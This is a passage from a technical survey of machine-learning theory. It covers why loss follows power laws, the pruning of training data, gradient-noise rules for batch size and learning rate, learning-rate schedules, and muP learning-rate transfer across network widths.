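L_∞ is the loss of a model that has learned every skill. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, is proportional to the number of parameters, N, and the excess loss falls as N^−α. The power law in how often skills are used therefore produces a power law in loss. This would also explain how individual abilities can appear suddenly while the average loss falls smoothly.

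Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 500 small puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, and the total loss fell as a power law. The measured exponents matched the theory only loosely. In one set of runs, the predicted exponent for training time was 0.29, and the measured value was about 0.45.

The theory was harder to apply to real language models. On most tokens, the loss fell at several model sizes instead of dropping once, so Michaud and colleagues had to suppose that most predictions draw on many skills. They conceded that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. To look for quanta directly, they took 10,000 tokens that a small model predicted well and grouped those with similar gradients, assuming that similar gradients mean the model used the same internal mechanism. Some groups corresponded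 to recognizable skills, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.

The sizes of these groups should also follow a power law. The measured loss exponent of 0.083 predicts a slope of −1.08, and the measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is weak support, because the Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 predicts a slope of −1.35, which is also within the margin, even though the two exponents differ by a factor of four. On the artificial puzzles, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1.

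The theory also implies that the exponent for data is α/(α+1), which is always smaller than the exponent for model size. Kaplan's exponents are in the opposite order, with 0.095 for data and 0.076 for size. Hoffmann's published exponents, 0.28 for data and 0.34 for size, looked slightly more favorable to the theory, but the later refit changed them to 0.366 and 0.348, reversing their order. Michaud and colleagues judged the existing results too messy to decide the matter.

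The sum over unlearned skills also appears in other theoretical work. Bahri and colleagues studied networks so wide that they behave like linear models with fixed features. The loss of these networks follows a power law if the importance of their features does. Maloney (2022) found that the loss in a model of this type levels off once the power law in the data ends (*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*).

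### Overlapping features

A language model represents each token as a vector of m numbers, where m is the model's width. The vocabulary may have more than 50,000 tokens, while the width is a few thousand at most. Only m vectors can be at right angles to one another in m dimensions, so the rest have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) traced the power law to this overlap in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*.

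The squares of a unit vector's m coordinates add up to 1, so if the vector favors no direction, each square averages 1/m. Its squared overlap with any other such vector therefore also averages 1/m. When the model reads out one token, it also picks up a little of the others, which causes an error proportional to the squared overlap. Doubling the width m should therefore halve this part of the loss.

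Liu and colleagues tested the idea in a small network that compressed and then reconstructed a list of features, and found that weight decay controlled how much the features overlapped. With strong weight decay, the network kept the most common features and dropped the others, and the loss depended on how often the dropped ones occurred, much as in the quanta account. When they replaced weight decay with a term that pushed every vector toward length one, the network kept all the features and let them overlap. The loss then fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies, though it fell faster when the frequencies were very uneven.

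They then examined four families of published language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between token vectors shrank roughly as 1/m, and the loss fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are slightly below the predicted 1.

This is a better result for language than the manifold account achieved, but it leaves out the step from width to parameter count. Developers budget for parameters, which depend on depth as well as width. Liu and colleagues converted Chinchilla's size exponent to a width exponent using the shapes that DeepMind's engineers had chosen for their models. They acknowledged that they could not predict the size exponent itself.

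Word frequencies may still matter. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) analyzed a much simpler language model that predicts each token from only the one before it. In the paper's formula, the loss depends on the model's width, the vocabulary size and how steeply token frequencies fall from common to rare. The formula closely matched experiments on two collections of text.

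Liu and colleagues recommended encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones. They suggested avoiding weight decay where training stays stable without it, and cited nGPT, a design that keeps vectors at a fixed length and trains faster. But nGPT already existed, and they were reinterpreting its success.

### Predicting the exponent from text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) came closest to calculating an exponent in advance. Its theory concerns how far back in a text a model can usefully look.

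Tokens that are far apart are less closely related than neighbors. Cagnetta and colleagues measured the correlation between tokens n places apart and found that it falls roughly as n^−β (a different β from Chinchilla's). In a sample of D tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about D^(−1/2). A model can learn from a real correlation only if it stands out from this noise, so the longest useful distance, n\*, is where the two are equal:

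(n\*)^−β = D^(−1/2), so n\* = D^(1/(2β))

A longer context makes the next token easier to predict, and the remaining uncertainty falls toward its minimum as n^−γ. Substituting n\* gives

L − L_∞ ∝ (n\*)^−γ = D^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a set of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, β was 0.88 and γ was 0.325, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, β was 0.94 and γ was 0.265, which gives 0.141. Doubling the text should cut the excess loss by about 12% for TinyStories and 9% for Wikipedia. Cagnetta and colleagues trained models on different amounts of each dataset, and the fitted exponents agreed with these predictions within error over most of the range.

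They adjusted nothing to make the loss curves fit. But they needed trained networks to estimate γ, because there are far too many possible contexts to count. Nobody could therefore have made the prediction before training a network. The argument isn't circular, because they estimated γ from how a well-trained model's loss falls with longer context and used it to predict how loss falls with more data.

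The test was also small. The useful context in these experiments reached a few tens of tokens, whereas developers now train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. In the Wikipedia text, correlations begin to fall at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so a larger dataset might follow a different exponent. The theory also covers only the amount of data, so it doesn't explain Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 for model size.

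It also assumes that a network quickly learns whatever lies within the useful distance. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this to fail for shallow networks, so the text alone does not determine the exponent. *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) similarly proves that, in networks without nonlinear functions, extra layers improve the training-time exponent on difficult tasks but do not change it on easy ones.

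### Pruning the training data

A theory that explains why loss falls so slowly may also show how to make it fall faster. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) made the clearest attempt to do this in *Beyond neural scaling laws*. They reasoned that a small exponent means most training examples are redundant, so discarding the right ones should make loss fall faster than a power law.

Sorscher and colleagues analyzed a perceptron, a single-layer classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. When training examples are chosen at random, its error falls as 1/D, where D is the number of examples. Most new examples lie far from the boundary, where the classifier is already right, so each adds less information than the one before. They calculated the effect of first training a rough classifier, using it to measure each example's distance from the boundary, and keeping only the closest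 examples, which are the hardest.

The calculation gave two results that nobody could have found by looking at an existing scaling curve. First, keeping the hardest examples helps only when data is plentiful. When data is scarce, it does worse than random selection, and it is better to keep the easiest examples. Second, if the fraction of data kept stays fixed, the error eventually returns to the old power law, but if that fraction shrinks as the original dataset grows, the error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept.

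The model trains on fewer examples than were collected. The exponential curve therefore suggests that training could take less compute, but practitioners still have to collect and score an ever larger pool of examples.

Image experiments supported both results. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, showed the same switch from easy to hard examples, which earlier pruning studies had missed. Error also fell faster than a power law on CIFAR-10, on pictures of house numbers and on ImageNet. Scoring the examples was difficult. Sorscher and colleagues compared ten scoring methods on ImageNet and found that most worked poorly, while the best needed a lot of computation and a label for every image. They devised one that needed less computation and no labels, and it did about as well as the best. An earlier method had discarded 20% of ImageNet without losing accuracy, and theirs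 could discard a similar share.

That is far short of an exponential gain, which requires discarding most of the data. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods of this type generally fail when they keep 30% of the data or less, and that most then do worse than random selection. If so, they fail where the theory predicts the largest benefit.

Every label in the perceptron model is correct, so hard examples are always informative. But a web page can be hard to predict either because it contains many unfamiliar facts or because it is garbled, and a difficulty score alone can't distinguish the two.

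### Why developers use the fitted curves

The documented decisions about GPT-3, Chinchilla, GPT-4 and Llama 3 drew on curves fitted to smaller models, and none required knowing why those curves are power laws. An explanation was available in 2020, when Kaplan co-wrote both OpenAI's scaling-law paper and the manifold paper. But a developer who used 4/d to calculate the exponent for language would have got 0.044 or less, while the measured curve already gave 0.076.

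Measurement also takes little compute. The largest of Meta's trial runs for Llama 3 used less than a three-thousandth of the final run's compute budget. Even if a theory predicted the exponent correctly, practitioners would still have to measure the constants A and B. Cagnetta and colleagues expect that architectures can share an exponent but differ substantially in such constants.

The theories of pruning and of language statistics do better on the other checks. Both made numerical or qualitative predictions that went beyond existing curves, and later comparisons with trained networks were consistent with those predictions. This is evidence for the explanations, but it doesn't show that developers chose a model or a dataset because of them.

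An explanation would be most valuable at scales too large for trial runs. Maloney's model suggests that a power law can end when the structure in the data runs out, and a developer about to extend a curve by a factor of several thousand would want to know where that happens. Cagnetta's formula might also help a developer choose between two collections of text by showing which will keep improving the model as more of it is added, although estimating γ still requires training a good model on each.

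## Gradient noise, batch size and learning-rate schedules

Developers can use a scaling law to choose a model's size and the amount of training text, but not its batch size or learning rate. Theory has had more influence on these last two settings, because analyzing gradient noise gives formulas for both.

Large batches matter because of parallel hardware. Engineers split a batch among many processors, each processor computes the gradient on its own share, and the system averages the results before it updates the weights. With hundreds of processors, a small batch gives each one too little work.

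### The linear rule

Krizhevsky (2014), in *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks*, trained an image classifier on up to eight processors and had to decide how to change the learning rate with the batch size. Theory suggested that if the batch becomes k times larger, the learning rate should be √k times higher, because the variance of the averaged gradient falls by a factor of k and the higher rate restores the variance of each step. Krizhevsky found that multiplying the rate by k worked better, and wrote, "I can't explain this discrepancy between theory and practice."

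At Facebook, Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, showed how far the linear rule could go. Their network, ResNet-50, took 29 hours to train on ImageNet with eight processors and batches of 256 images. They raised the batch to 8,192 images on 256 processors and finished in one hour. The network still saw every image 90 times, but it made about 14,000 updates instead of 450,000. Its error was 23.74%, compared with 23.60% for the small batch, a difference about as large as the random variation between runs. The learning rate made all the difference:

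| Learning rate at batch 8,192 | Error |
|---|---|
| 0.1, unchanged from batch 256 | 41.67% |
| 0.57, by the square-root rule | 26.22% |
| 3.2, by the linear rule | 23.74% |

The linear rule needed a warmup at the start of training, so Goyal and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually from 0.1 to 3.2 over the first five passes through the data. Without the warmup, the error was 24.84%. The rule also worked less well for very large batches. Error began to rise with batches above 8,192, and training diverged above about 65,000.

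Other teams adopted the recipe within months. *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (2017) used linear scaling with warmup as its starting point and noted that linear scaling works much better in networks with batch normalization. *ImageNet Training in Minutes* (2017) listed linear scaling and warmup as the state of the art.

Goyal and colleagues gave an informal reason for the rule. Suppose training takes k steps, each on a small batch with learning rate η. If the gradient barely changes during those steps, one step on all k batches with learning rate kη moves the weights to nearly the same place. The approximation fails early in training, when the network changes quickly, and when one large step replaces too many small ones.

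### Training as a noisy process

The noise model makes this argument more precise. The gradient from a batch of B examples equals the true gradient, ∇L, plus a random error with covariance Σ/B, where Σ describes how much the gradient varies from one example to the next. Processing E examples takes E/B steps. If ∇L and Σ stay roughly constant over that stretch, the weights move by

average: −(E/B) · η∇L = −E(η/B)∇L

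variance: (E/B) · η²Σ/B = E(η/B)²Σ

Over a fixed number of examples, the average movement and random spread of the weights depend on the learning rate η and the batch size B only through the ratio η/B. A developer who doubles both η and B therefore leaves the movement and spread unchanged.

The older argument for the square-root rule kept the variance of a single step constant but did not account for larger batches meaning fewer steps. By the same calculation, with a batch 32 times larger, the square-root rule cuts the average movement to 18% of what it was, and leaving the learning rate unchanged cuts it to 3%. Goyal and colleagues measured higher error where the movement was smaller.

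For small steps, training approximates a continuous random process, which mathematicians describe with a stochastic differential equation:

dθ = −∇L dt + √(η/B) · Σ^(1/2) dW

The first term pulls the weights downhill. The second shakes them at random, in the way that collisions with molecules shake a speck of dust in water, and each training step advances the time t by η. *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) calls η/B the temperature, and notes that the linear rule holds only while the learning rate is far below a critical value. (Whether the shaking also helps a network on new data is a separate question.)

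Here the regularity was observed before it was well explained. Krizhevsky followed measurements that contradicted the theory of the time. The better explanation that came later was useful mainly because it also worked for a different optimizer.

### The square-root rule for Adam

Developers usually train language models with Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight separately. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the gradient's square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A simpler relative, RMSprop, divides the current gradient g instead:

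θ ← θ − ηg/√v

where v is the running average of g² (a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, worked out how these optimizers respond to batch size.

Consider one weight whose true gradient is ḡ. If noise dominates, √v is about as large as the noise, which is s/√B for some constant s. Each step then has an average size of ηḡ√B/s and a variance of about η². Over E examples,

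average: (E/B) · ηḡ√B/s = E(η/√B)ḡ/s

variance: (E/B) · η² = E(η/√B)²

With Adam, both depend on η/√B, so the learning rate should grow as the square root of the batch size. A larger batch has less gradient noise, so Adam divides by a smaller number and takes longer steps. The learning rate only has to provide the rest of the increase in step length.

Malladi and colleagues proved the result for general losses, under conditions on the noise. They also derived rules for Adam's other settings. When the batch grows by a factor of κ, an averaging constant β should become 1 − κ(1 − β), so that the running averages cover the same number of examples. With a batch 16 times larger, 0.999 becomes 0.984. The rule can't be applied literally in every case, because the constant for the average of the gradient itself is commonly 0.9, which would become negative with a batch more than ten times larger.

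In their tests on small photographs, accuracy at batch sizes of 256 and 8,192 differed by at most 3 percentage points. In larger experiments, the gap was at most 1.5 points for images and 0.5 in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) for language. These gaps are wider than the one Goyal and colleagues found for the linear rule.

Here too, the derivation came after the rule. Malladi and colleagues note that the developers of the LAMB optimizer had already found square-root scaling by experiment. The theory added the reason for the different exponent and the changes to β.

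Later work has qualified the argument for square-root scaling. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) finds that it is one of several consistent possibilities. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) warns that a rule derived from the differential equation alone can be wrong, and recommends holding fixed a quantity engineers care about, such as the final loss.

### How large a batch is worth using

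An engineer can use these rules to adjust the learning rate when the batch size changes, but not to decide when to stop enlarging the batch. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) used gradient noise to derive a limit on batch size.

Let G be the true gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves in each direction. After one step with learning rate η, the average loss is about

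L − η|G|² + ½η²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

The term η|G|² is the gain from moving downhill. GᵀHG is the penalty for overshooting on a curved surface, and tr(HΣ)/B is the penalty for noise, which shrinks as the batch grows. Choosing η to minimize the whole expression gives

best rate = η_max/(1 + B_noise/B)

best improvement = ΔL_max/(1 + B_noise/B)

where η_max and ΔL_max are the values without noise, and

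B_noise = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG)

is the gradient noise scale. H is far too large to compute for a real network. If the loss curved equally in every direction, H would cancel and leave

B_simple = tr(Σ)/|G|²

The gradient noise scale is the variance of the gradient across examples, summed over all the weights, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. If this ratio is 1,000, noise and signal are equal in a gradient averaged over a batch of 1,000 examples.

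Engineers can measure B_simple with almost no extra computation. The squared length of the gradient from a batch of size B is, on average, |G|² + tr(Σ)/B. When many processors split a batch, each computes a gradient from its own small share, and the system averages these to get the gradient for the whole batch. The squared lengths at these two batch sizes give two equations for the two unknowns, |G|² and tr(Σ).

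The same formula gives the price of a large batch. Suppose the noise scale stays constant during training, and let S_min be the number of steps needed with an unlimited batch. Each real step makes only 1/(1 + B_noise/B) as much progress, so the number of steps is

S = S_min(1 + B_noise/B)

The number of examples is B times the number of steps:

E = E_min(1 + B/B_noise), where E_min = B_noise · S_min

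Moving the 1s to the left and multiplying gives a hyperbola:

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

Fewer steps mean a shorter run, and fewer examples mean less computation. When the batch equals the noise scale, both brackets equal 1, so training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples:

| Batch size ÷ noise scale | Steps ÷ minimum | Examples ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|
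| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

Raising the batch size from a tenth of the noise scale to the noise scale cuts the number of training steps by a factor of more than five and less than doubles the computation. Raising it another tenfold saves less than half of the remaining steps and multiplies the computation by more than five. McCandlish and colleagues called the batch size at this turning point, E_min/S_min, the critical batch size.

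They tested the prediction by training networks at many batch sizes, tuning the learning rate for each, and fitting the hyperbola to the results. The fitted critical batch size could then be compared with the noise scale measured during a single run. Averaged over training, some of the results were:

| Task | Critical batch size | Noise scale |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers, autoencoder (images) | 40 | 2 |
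| House numbers, classifier (images) | 500 | 4,000 |
| ImageNet (images) | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Language model (tokens) | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Dota, one against one (game frames) | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |

The noise scale's estimate of the useful batch size was often wrong by a factor of about ten, and by twenty for the autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input. But the useful batch size varied so widely between tasks that even a rough estimate could spare an engineer a long search.

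The formula for the best learning rate also accounts for the limits that Goyal and colleagues ran into. The best rate grows in proportion to the batch, as the linear rule requires, while the batch is much smaller than the noise scale, and then levels off. The noise scale for ImageNet was about 4,000 early in training, so going from a batch of 256 to 8,192 should multiply the best rate by about 11, not the 32 given by the linear rule. With the later average of 30,000, it should multiply the rate by about 25. This would explain why the linear rule needed a warmup, although McCandlish and colleagues left warmup out of their analysis.

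For Adam and RMSprop, the best learning rate in their experiments grew as the batch size raised to a power between 0.5 and 1, depending on the task. The square-root rule, a power of 0.5, is at the low end of that range.

### From GPT-3 to direct measurement

OpenAI used the noise scale when it trained GPT-3, according to *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which cites an explicit mention in the GPT-3 paper. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei also co-wrote that GPT-3 paper. This is a better example of theory guiding practice than GPT-3's size, which followed a fitted curve. The noise scale was derived mathematically, its inventors had already tested it on other tasks, and finding the critical batch size by trial would have taken many full training runs.

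McCandlish and colleagues had also expected from the theory that model size would matter little in itself. Larger models would tolerate larger batches only because they reach a lower loss, where the gradient is smaller and noise matters more. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) separated the effects of model size and data in language models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It defined the critical batch size more strictly, as the largest batch size at which training takes at most 20% more steps than under perfect scaling. On the hyperbola, that is roughly a fifth of the critical batch size under the earlier definition.

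With N in millions of parameters and batches counted in sequences of 512 tokens, they found

B_crit = 93.20 · N^0.47 when data grew in proportion to the model

B_crit = 621.341 · N^0.087 when the amount of data stayed fixed

Doubling the model and its data together raises the critical batch size by 39%, while doubling the model alone raises it by only 6%. Training a model of fixed size for longer raised the critical batch size about as fast as increasing both, so the amount of data accounts for most of the growth.

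Zhang and colleagues offered a theoretical reason for each result. Very wide networks train almost identically whatever their exact width, if engineers scale the settings correctly, so extra width eventually stops affecting the critical batch size. For data, they proved that in linear regression the best batch size can grow as a power of the number of examples. The exponent depends on properties of the data that nobody has measured for language, so the value of 0.47 still comes from fitting experimental results.

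At least one team has used the critical batch size to set its batches. For experiments on 1 billion to 152 billion tokens, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) took the critical batch size as 22.91 · D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens, then subtracted 20% for safety and rounded down to a power of two. For 10 billion training tokens, the formula gives about 1.15 million tokens, which the subtraction and rounding reduce to a batch of 524,288.

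Merrill and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, questioned the noise scale. Its derivation assumes plain gradient descent, and the version people measure also assumes equal curvature in every direction. Neither assumption holds for a language model trained with Adam, so they measured the critical batch size directly in the open OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. From a saved point in training, they trained several copies on 2 billion more tokens each, using different batch sizes and scaling the learning rate by the square-root rule. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at smaller batch sizes.

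In both models, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and leveled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude, and in the larger model did not follow the same trend. The two methods define the critical batch size somewhat differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. If the noise scale was also too low for GPT-3, OpenAI would have lost time rather than computation, because training with a batch below the critical size takes more steps but wastes few examples.

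Since the critical batch size grows during training, Merrill and colleagues tried a batch warmup. They began a 1-billion-parameter model with 1,024 documents per batch and doubled this after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion, multiplying the learning rate by √2 each time. They compared it with two fixed batch sizes:

| Documents per batch | Final loss | Loss on correct answers | Steps saved |
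|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.5486 | 0.9999 | 0% |
| 1,024 rising to 4,096 | 2.5433 | 1.0076 | 43% |
| 4,096 | 2.5506 | 1.0193 | 75% |

The third column is the loss on correct answers to standard test questions, in bits per byte (lower is better). Batch warmup saved many steps, but the evidence that it did so without making the model worse is weaker. Its final loss was 0.0053 lower than the small batch's, which is a smaller difference than the one Merrill and colleagues had treated as a tie, and the small batch did better on the test questions. The large fixed batch saved even more steps, and its final loss was only 0.002 above the small batch's. The test question results are a clearer reason than final loss to prefer warmup to a large batch throughout training.

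### A bound that resembles real loss curves

The noise depends on η/B, the ratio of learning rate to batch size, so lowering the learning rate over a run reduces the noise in much the same way as enlarging the batch. Large steps make fast progress early, and smaller steps later let the weights settle.

The usual learning-rate schedule for language models has been a cosine curve. After warmup, the rate falls slowly, then faster, then slowly again until it is close to zero. Engineers have to choose the length of the run in advance because the whole curve depends on it. A newer schedule, warmup-stable-decay, holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it to zero over roughly the last fifth. Engineers can extend the constant part, or start decays from several points in it to get models trained for different lengths of time. The loss falls slowly during the constant part and drops sharply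 once the decay begins.

In *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025), Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues found the same shapes in a formula from convex optimization. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so all its low points are equally low, but a neural network's loss is not convex. The formula gives an upper limit on how far the loss can be from its minimum after T steps. Defazio and colleagues had proved nearly the same formula in 2023.

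Write the learning rate at step t as γs_t, where γ is the base rate and s_t gives the schedule's shape. Let R be the distance from the starting weights to the minimum, and G the largest typical length of a gradient. Then the average excess loss is at most

R²/(2γ Σs_t) + (γG²/2) · [Σs_t²/Σs_t + P]

where the sums run over all T steps and

P = Σ_{k<T} (s_k / Σ_{t>k} s_t) · (Σ_{t≥k} s_t² / Σ_{t≥k} s_t)

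The first part falls as the steps add up, because the weights have a distance R to cover. The rest comes from large steps. P depends on how large each step is relative to all the steps still to come, so it grows if the rate stays high when little training remains to correct the error.

A constant rate shows the problem. With k steps left, the term in P is 1/k, and these terms add up to roughly the logarithm of T. If the rate falls in a straight line to zero, each term is about 4/(3T) and they add up to only 4/3, however long the run. With the best base rate for each schedule, the bound is a multiple of RG/√T. For a run of 100,000 steps, the multiples are:

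| Schedule | Multiple of RG/√T |
|---|---|
| Constant | 3.62 |
| Constant, then linear decay over the last 20% | 2.16 |
| Cosine | 2.06 |
| Linear decay throughout | 2.00 |

The three schedules that end near zero have similar bounds, consistent with engineers' earlier finding that cosine and warmup-stable-decay perform about equally well. When Schaipp and colleagues plotted the bound over time, it resembled the loss curves of a 210-million-parameter language model, including the sudden drop during the final decay. The best base learning rate for cosine was about twice that for warmup-stable-decay, and both fell as 1/√T, which agreed with earlier experiments.

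This agreement is hard to interpret. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, which can hold without resembling what happens in practice. It also describes plain gradient descent on a convex loss, whereas the experiments used a version of Adam on a non-convex loss. The agreement also depends on the choice of bound. A more standard one, which covers the best step so far instead of the last, looks nothing like the real curves, and the sharp drop is clear only if the gradients do not shrink toward zero during training. Other researchers attribute the drop to the shape of the loss, which they picture as a river valley where the weights bounce between the walls while the learning rate is high, then sink to the river when it falls. Schaipp and colleagues reproduced the drop in a simple convex problem, so it doesn't require a special landscape.

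They then used the bound to choose settings in two situations. The first was extending a training run. The best base rate falls as 1/√T, so it is about 29% lower for a run twice as long, and an engineer who has already trained at the old rate can use the bound to choose the rate for the remaining steps. The second was tuning the base rate on one schedule and converting it for another. Both uses noticeably improved models of 124 million and 210 million parameters, and extended runs that changed the rate did better than those that kept the old one. These models are tiny by current standards, so the gains may not carry over to the largest runs.

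This theory had little influence on the schedules themselves. Schaipp and colleagues write that recent advances in scheduling, including the cosine schedule and late decay, came almost entirely from experiments. Linear decay has stronger theoretical support because it achieves the best possible guarantee for a class of convex problems. But Defazio and colleagues also found that it performed best on average when they compared schedules across many tasks, so engineers could have arrived at it through experiments alone. In their batch-size experiments, Zhang and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after warmup instead of decaying it, and evaluated a running average of the weights. This performed as well as the cosine schedule and let them stop training whenever a model reached its target loss.

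## Network width, learning-rate transfer and the Muon optimizer

The best learning rate also depends on a network's width, the number of units in each layer. Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, trained small image classifiers at widths from 256 to 8,192 and found that the best rate shifted by about a factor of ten. The widest network trained very badly or diverged at the rate that suited the narrowest. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, found a similar shift in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The best of the rates they tried was 0.003 at width 256, 0.001 at width 512 and 0.0003 at width 1,024.

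Developers can measure the best learning rate on several small models and extrapolate to larger ones, as with a scaling law, or they can work out from theory how the rate should change with width.

### Two kinds of infinitely wide network

Theorists often let the width go to infinity because sums over many random weights become predictable. A unit in a layer of width n multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds the results. If the starting weights are random with an average of zero, the terms partly cancel and the typical size of the sum grows as √n. Engineers therefore give the weights a typical starting size of 1/√n, which keeps the sum at about 1 for any width.

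Simon and colleagues describe what happened when theorists trained infinitely wide networks that started this way. Each weight moved by a negligible amount, but there were so many weights that the output still changed. When no weight moves far, the network behaves almost like

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where θ₀ is the starting weights. This is a linear model, and its features, the entries of ∇f(x; θ₀), stay frozen throughout training. For a squared-error loss, its training depends on the features only through the neural tangent kernel,

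K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

which measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output for x. Theorists can solve this model and predict its test error accurately. But its hidden layers represent a picture in the same way after training as before, whereas real networks learn new features. The theory therefore tends to overestimate how much data a real network needs.

A different limit appears if the output layer's starting weights shrink as 1/n instead of 1/√n. The output then starts near zero, so the weights have to move further to fit the data, and the hidden features change. Simon and colleagues show the contrast by training a 200-unit network to imitate a three-unit one. The weights grew and lined up with those of the three units when the output was multiplied by 0.1, but barely moved when it was multiplied by 30, although the loss still fell.

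In 2021, Yang and Hu worked out rules for reaching the feature-learning limit in networks of any depth and called them the maximal update parameterization, or muP. According to *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026), the original purpose was to study feature learning, not to tune models. muP became useful in practice because of the limit itself. If all sufficiently wide networks behave almost like the same infinite one, the best settings for one should be nearly the best for another.

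### Why Adam's learning rate should fall with width

The rule for hidden layers follows from a short calculation. Take one unit with n inputs:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose each input is about 1 in size and each starting weight about 1/√n, so that y starts at about 1. The gradient for weight wᵢ is δxᵢ, where δ is the gradient with respect to y. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, which leaves little more than the sign, so each weight moves by about η:

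Δwᵢ ≈ −η · sign(δ) · sign(xᵢ)

If the network now sees the same input again, y has changed by

Δy = Σ Δwᵢxᵢ ≈ −η · sign(δ) · Σ|xᵢ| ≈ −η · sign(δ) · n

The starting weights' contributions to y mostly cancel because their signs are random, but the steps all have signs that match their inputs, so their contributions add up without canceling. The change in y therefore grows in proportion to n, and the learning rate has to fall as 1/n to keep that change constant.

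Going from width 256 to 4,096 makes the layer 16 times wider. With a rate of 0.001, one step changes y by about 0.26 in the narrow network and about 4.1 in the wide one, which is four times the size of y. muP divides the wide network's rate by 16, to 0.0000625, which brings the change back to 0.26. The starting weights are also smaller in the wide network, about 0.016 instead of 0.063. Each step therefore changes a weight by about 1.6% of its size in the narrow network and 0.4% in the wide one. This relative change falls by a factor of 4, the square root of the 16-fold increase in width.

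For Adam, Yang and colleagues give different rules for three types of weights:

| Weights | Variance at the start | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | constant | constant |
| Hidden layers | 1/n | 1/n |
| Output layer | 1/n² | 1/n |

The embedding table keeps its learning rate because the network looks up one row for each token without summing across the width. muP also changes attention, the part of a transformer that compares tokens to decide which ones to draw on. Each comparison multiplies two vectors of d numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. Engineers usually divide the sum by √d, which suits unrelated vectors. muP divides by d instead, on the expectation that training makes the vectors line up.

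### Tuning a small model to train a large one

To use muP, an engineer sets up the large model by these rules, tunes a small version, and copies the settings across. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much computation as the pretraining. They also carried settings from a 13-million-parameter model to BERT-large, an older language model with 350 million parameters, and again beat the published results. That tuning took about as much computation as training BERT-large once.

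In these comparisons, the copied settings were better than the ones other developers had published, but the earlier developers may have tuned less, so the results don't show that 1/n is exactly the right rule. The width experiments test the rule more directly. In the image classifiers, the learning rate that was best at width 128 was also best at width 8,192.

The theory covers only changes in width. Yang and colleagues had experimental evidence that settings also carry over to different depths, batch sizes and training lengths, but they had no derivation for this. They listed weight decay among the settings that do not transfer.

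Several developers have since used muP. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, list models with published recipes and others for which the evidence is indirect:

| Model | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Command A, Falcon-H1 | The published recipe includes a variant of muP |
| Llama 4 | Meta named an internal technique, MetaP, that probably scales learning rates in a similar way |
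| Grok-2 | The model's configuration files suggest muP |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI's report cites a muP paper that its staff co-wrote |

A citation doesn't prove that OpenAI used the method. Falcon-H1 is also a doubtful case, because Seo and colleagues write that its developers tuned 35 separate multipliers mainly for stability and performance, not to transfer a learning rate.

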